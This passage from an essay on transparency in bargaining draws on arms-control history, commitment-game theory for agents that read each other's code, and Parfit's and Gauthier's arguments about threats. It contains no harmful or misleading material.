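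| Negotiation | Could rivals monitor from outside? | Would inspections expose other secrets? | Result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Large warships, between the world wars | Yes | Neither side needed them | Deal without inspections |
| Air and land forces, between the world wars | No | Yes | No deal |
| Strategic missiles, SALT I | Yes, by satellite | Neither side needed them | Deal without inspections |
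| Intermediate-range missiles, 1980–83 | No | Yes | No deal |
| Intermediate-range missiles, 1985–87 | No | Much less, after a redesign | Deal with inspections |
| Iraq's weapons programmes, 1990–2003 | No | Yes | No deal |

Between the wars, spies could count battleships because each took years to build in an open yard. Aircraft were harder to monitor, because a factory that made commercial planes could soon make bombers. France wanted inspections of air and land forces, but Britain refused because it wanted to hide weakness, not cheating. British ministers feared that inspectors would find how few stocks the country had, a condition that the First Lord of the Admiralty called the "bareness of the cupboard". France would then have doubted Britain's promise to defend it against Germany.

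Iraq is the most striking case. It had suspended its programmes for weapons of mass destruction by 1996, and it had no such weapons when the United States invaded in 2003. Yet it obstructed inspectors, nearly always at sites connected with Saddam Hussein's safety. His palaces were large enough to hide weapons work, but he also lived in them. The office responsible for concealing the weapons programmes also ran his personal security. The United States was trying to have him overthrown, and the CIA had penetrated earlier inspection teams. In recordings of Saddam's meetings, officials discuss whether the inspectors' latest request would endanger the regime.

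American officials took the obstruction as evidence that Iraq had weapons to hide. They reasoned, as buyers do when unravelling works, that an innocent state would have opened up. That inference is sound only if openness does almost no harm to the innocent, and for Saddam it might have been fatal. In the model, too, a state without a deal stays closed even when everyone knows it is arming. Coe and Vaynman explain that it does so to protect its position in a conflict, not to hide the arming.

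Coe and Vaynman conclude that without the trade-off, the United States could have satisfied itself and the two countries would have avoided the war. This is a strong claim about a single case. Iraq planned to resume its programmes once sanctions ended, so a lasting deal would have needed intrusive inspections for as long as Iraq kept that plan.

The negotiations over intermediate-range missiles give better evidence, because the weapons and the two superpowers stayed the same while the method of inspection changed. In the early 1980s the United States proposed inspections at any time and in any place. The Soviet Union refused, and American officials eventually decided they couldn't accept their own proposal, because it would have let Soviet inspectors into sensitive factories. In the second round the United States asked for access to only one production facility. It also devised a sensor that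 would show whether a missile leaving the plant was a banned type, without revealing how the permitted missiles worked. The two sides then signed the Intermediate Nuclear Forces Treaty. The sensor doesn't fully explain the agreement, because Soviet leaders had meanwhile concluded that their generals were mostly protecting themselves from embarrassment.

The sensor widens the gap between cooperators and defectors by reducing the exposure cost for a state that complies, without making it easier to cheat. A neutral inspector who reports only whether a state is complying would do the same if both states trusted him, but Iraq's experience shows why they might not. The nuclear deal with Iran avoided the problem by covering reactors and centrifuge plants closely while leaving out military bases, where inspectors could have identified targets for attack.

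Coe and Vaynman chose the settings themselves, and the arms races in them make up almost 40% of all arming in the past two centuries. The figure measures the size of those races, not how many deals failed because of the trade-off. Other factors also affect arms control. Vaynman's later book, *Enemies in Agreement* (2026), argues that uncertainty caused by political change at home can make arms control possible, according to the book's New Books Network page. States had also abandoned several treaties, including the missile treaty, before Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022, according to the American Academy of Arts and Sciences' *The Future of Nuclear Arms Control*. A year after the invasion, Russia suspended its part in the transparency process of New START, another nuclear treaty.

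### Showing only those who promise not to take advantage

B could safely be transparent if A could make a binding promise not to exploit what she saw. DiGiovanni and Clifton, of the Center on Long-Term Risk, a research group in London, ask what players could achieve if they could make such promises and check each other's.

Their example is a dispute over territory. Country 1 proposes a division, and if country 2 rejects it, they fight. Only country 2 knows whether it is strong or weak. It also has a weak point in one of two places. Country 1 would gain from a sneak attack on the weak point but lose more by attacking the wrong place, so it won't guess. Inspectors who measured country 2's strength would also find the weak point.

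Suppose a strong country 2 would win a war 70% of the time and a weak one 30%, the territory is worth 1, and each side loses 0.1 by fighting. Country 1 thinks there is a 60% chance that country 2 is strong. Its best offer is 0.2, which only a weak country 2 would accept, so a strong country 2 fights and expects 0.6. If a strong country 2 let inspectors in, country 1 would offer it 0.6 without a war, but would then attack the weak point. Suppose country 1 gains 0.05 from that attack and country 2 loses 0.15.

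| What a strong country 2 does | Country 1 gets | Country 2 gets |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Stays closed, and they fight | 0.20 | 0.60 |
| Opens up without conditions | 0.45 | 0.45 |
| Opens up only if country 1 has bound itself to offer 0.7 and not to attack | 0.30 | 0.70 |

Country 1 would most like unconditional openness, but country 2 would rather fight than accept it. Conditional openness gives both countries 0.1 more than war. A weak country 2 would also gain from conditional openness, getting 0.3 instead of 0.2.

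The general theorem concerns what DiGiovanni and Clifton call commitment games, in which each player chooses a device that determines what he will do and whom he will show his private information to, depending on the other players' devices. They prove that an outcome can be an equilibrium exactly when the players can bring it about and it gives each of them at least as much as he could secure if the others did their best to punish him. This includes every efficient outcome, meaning one in which nobody could do better without someone else doing worse.

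The devices that achieve this are simple. If every player uses the agreed device, each discloses everything and plays his part. If one player chooses a different device, the others share information among themselves and punish him. They have to withhold the information from him because he might be able to escape the punishment if he knew it. Earlier devices, by Peters and Szentes, disclosed unconditionally, which left the punishers open to exploitation.

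The theorem rests on demanding assumptions:

- Players can withhold the truth but can't fake it, which rules out mimics.
- Each player can see the others' devices, and nobody can depart from his own.
- The players choose their devices at the same time and independently.
- They share the same initial beliefs about what private information each might have, and can all observe the same random signal.

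If players disclose only to those who disclose in return, they might also all end up waiting for each other. The devices in the theorem avoid this by checking whether the others are exactly the agreed ones, so, like CliqueBot, they fail over trivial differences. DiGiovanni and Clifton therefore also construct a program that responds to how the other program behaves. It simulates the other program, then discloses and cooperates if the other does so with it. With a small probability ε, it discloses and cooperates without checking, which stops the programs from simulating each other forever. The programs have no information about how deep in the chain of simulations they are, so they can't distinguish a simulation from the real game.

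A cheat can gain a little from the unconditional cooperation, but his expected gain is at most u[(1 − ε)⁻² − 1], where u is the highest payoff in the game. If u is 3 and ε is 1%, this limit is about 0.06.

Whether players need such devices depends on which facts they can reveal separately. *Commitment games with conditional information revelation* (2022), an earlier version of DiGiovanni and Clifton's paper, points out that if country 2 could prove its strength without revealing its weak point, ordinary disclosure would be enough. Silence would then imply weakness, as in the bicycle market. The American missile sensor similarly separated the fact inspectors needed from those that could do harm.

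This separation may be hard to achieve for programs, because a player that shares its source code may also reveal its private information. DiGiovanni and Clifton suggest keeping the code for decisions apart from the code for secrets. They also suggest placing copies of both agents in a sealed box, where the copies can read each other in full but can report only what the agents' devices allow. If a copy tries to send out anything else, the box deletes its contents. They describe their framework as an ideal standard that neither human institutions nor AI systems could meet at the time of writing.

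Coe and Vaynman's pessimism and DiGiovanni and Clifton's optimism are therefore compatible. Both papers show that openness invites exploitation by the observer, but Coe and Vaynman assume that states can't bind themselves, while DiGiovanni and Clifton assume that agents can. Judging by the past century, the first assumption fits states much better.

### Transparency also helps people who make threats

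If others can verify that Bill will keep his promises, they can also verify that he will carry out his threats. Suppose he demands Rose's cap for nothing and threatens to do something that leaves each of them with −1 if she refuses. If she gives in, she gets 0 and he gets 3. If she refuses and he is bluffing, each keeps their own cap and gets 1. If she can't tell whether he is bluffing and believes that one person in ten would carry out such a threat, she expects 0.8 on average from refusing, so she refuses. If she can see that he would carry it out, she gives in to avoid the −1.

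In *Bombs and Coconuts, or Rational Irrationality*, Parfit illustrates his objection about threats with two people on a desert island who are transparent to each other. The first man becomes disposed to carry out threats, and plans to enslave the second by regularly threatening to set off a bomb. The second man can stay free only by becoming disposed to ignore threats. After he does so, the first man has a momentary lapse and threatens to blow them both up over a coconut. The second man had good reason to acquire his disposition, but the question is whether it is now rational for him to act on it and die.

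Gauthier at first accepted that it was rational for the man to die for a coconut. He later held that it is rational to act on a disposition only if one still has reason to believe that acquiring it made one's life go better. Parfit replied that the disposition might already have saved the man's life once, in which case it would still be rational for him to die for a coconut. Gauthier could avoid this conclusion by requiring that the disposition benefit its owner at the time of acting, but then he would lose his case for keeping promises. Being trustworthy helps Bill while he and Rose are making their agreement, but on the morning he has to post his cap, he would do better to lose the disposition long enough to keep the cap.

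Gauthier's claim about detection can still be true despite this objection. But the example shows that transparency rewards any disposition that changes how others behave, even one that makes them worse off.

Later work at the Center on Long-Term Risk examines this danger for agents that can read each other's code. In *Individually incentivized safe Pareto improvements in open-source bargaining*, Macé, DiGiovanni and Clifton (2024) acknowledge that transparency may make aggressive commitments more credible and so more attractive. If two agents each commit to a demand that the other has committed to reject, they may end up at war. Macé and colleagues look for strategies that limit the damage without requiring the agents to agree on what is fair.

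One way is for agents to commit in advance to replace a bad outcome with a better one. Two countries that would otherwise fight over a territory could instead hold a lottery that gives each the same chance of getting it as war would have. Both are better off, but they may disagree about which lottery to hold. Macé and colleagues construct strategies that overcome this disagreement. Each agent has its own reason to adopt one, and if all do, every agent gets at least what it would under the efficient outcome it likes least.

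This guarantee can be small. Suppose two agents could peacefully divide 10 in any way, and a war would leave each with −5. Each agent's least preferred efficient outcome is the one in which the other takes all 10, so the guarantee is 0. This rules out the war, but an agent may end up no better off than if it had surrendered completely.

The result also holds only if every agent knows all the others' possible strategies and payoffs and is sure that their commitments are real. No agent can expect the others to bargain harder because it has adopted the safer strategy. The agents must also commit independently, unlike on Parfit's island, where one man had already become a threat-fulfiller when the other chose how to respond. If agents can see and react to each other's commitments, each may gain by committing first, and the guarantee doesn't apply.
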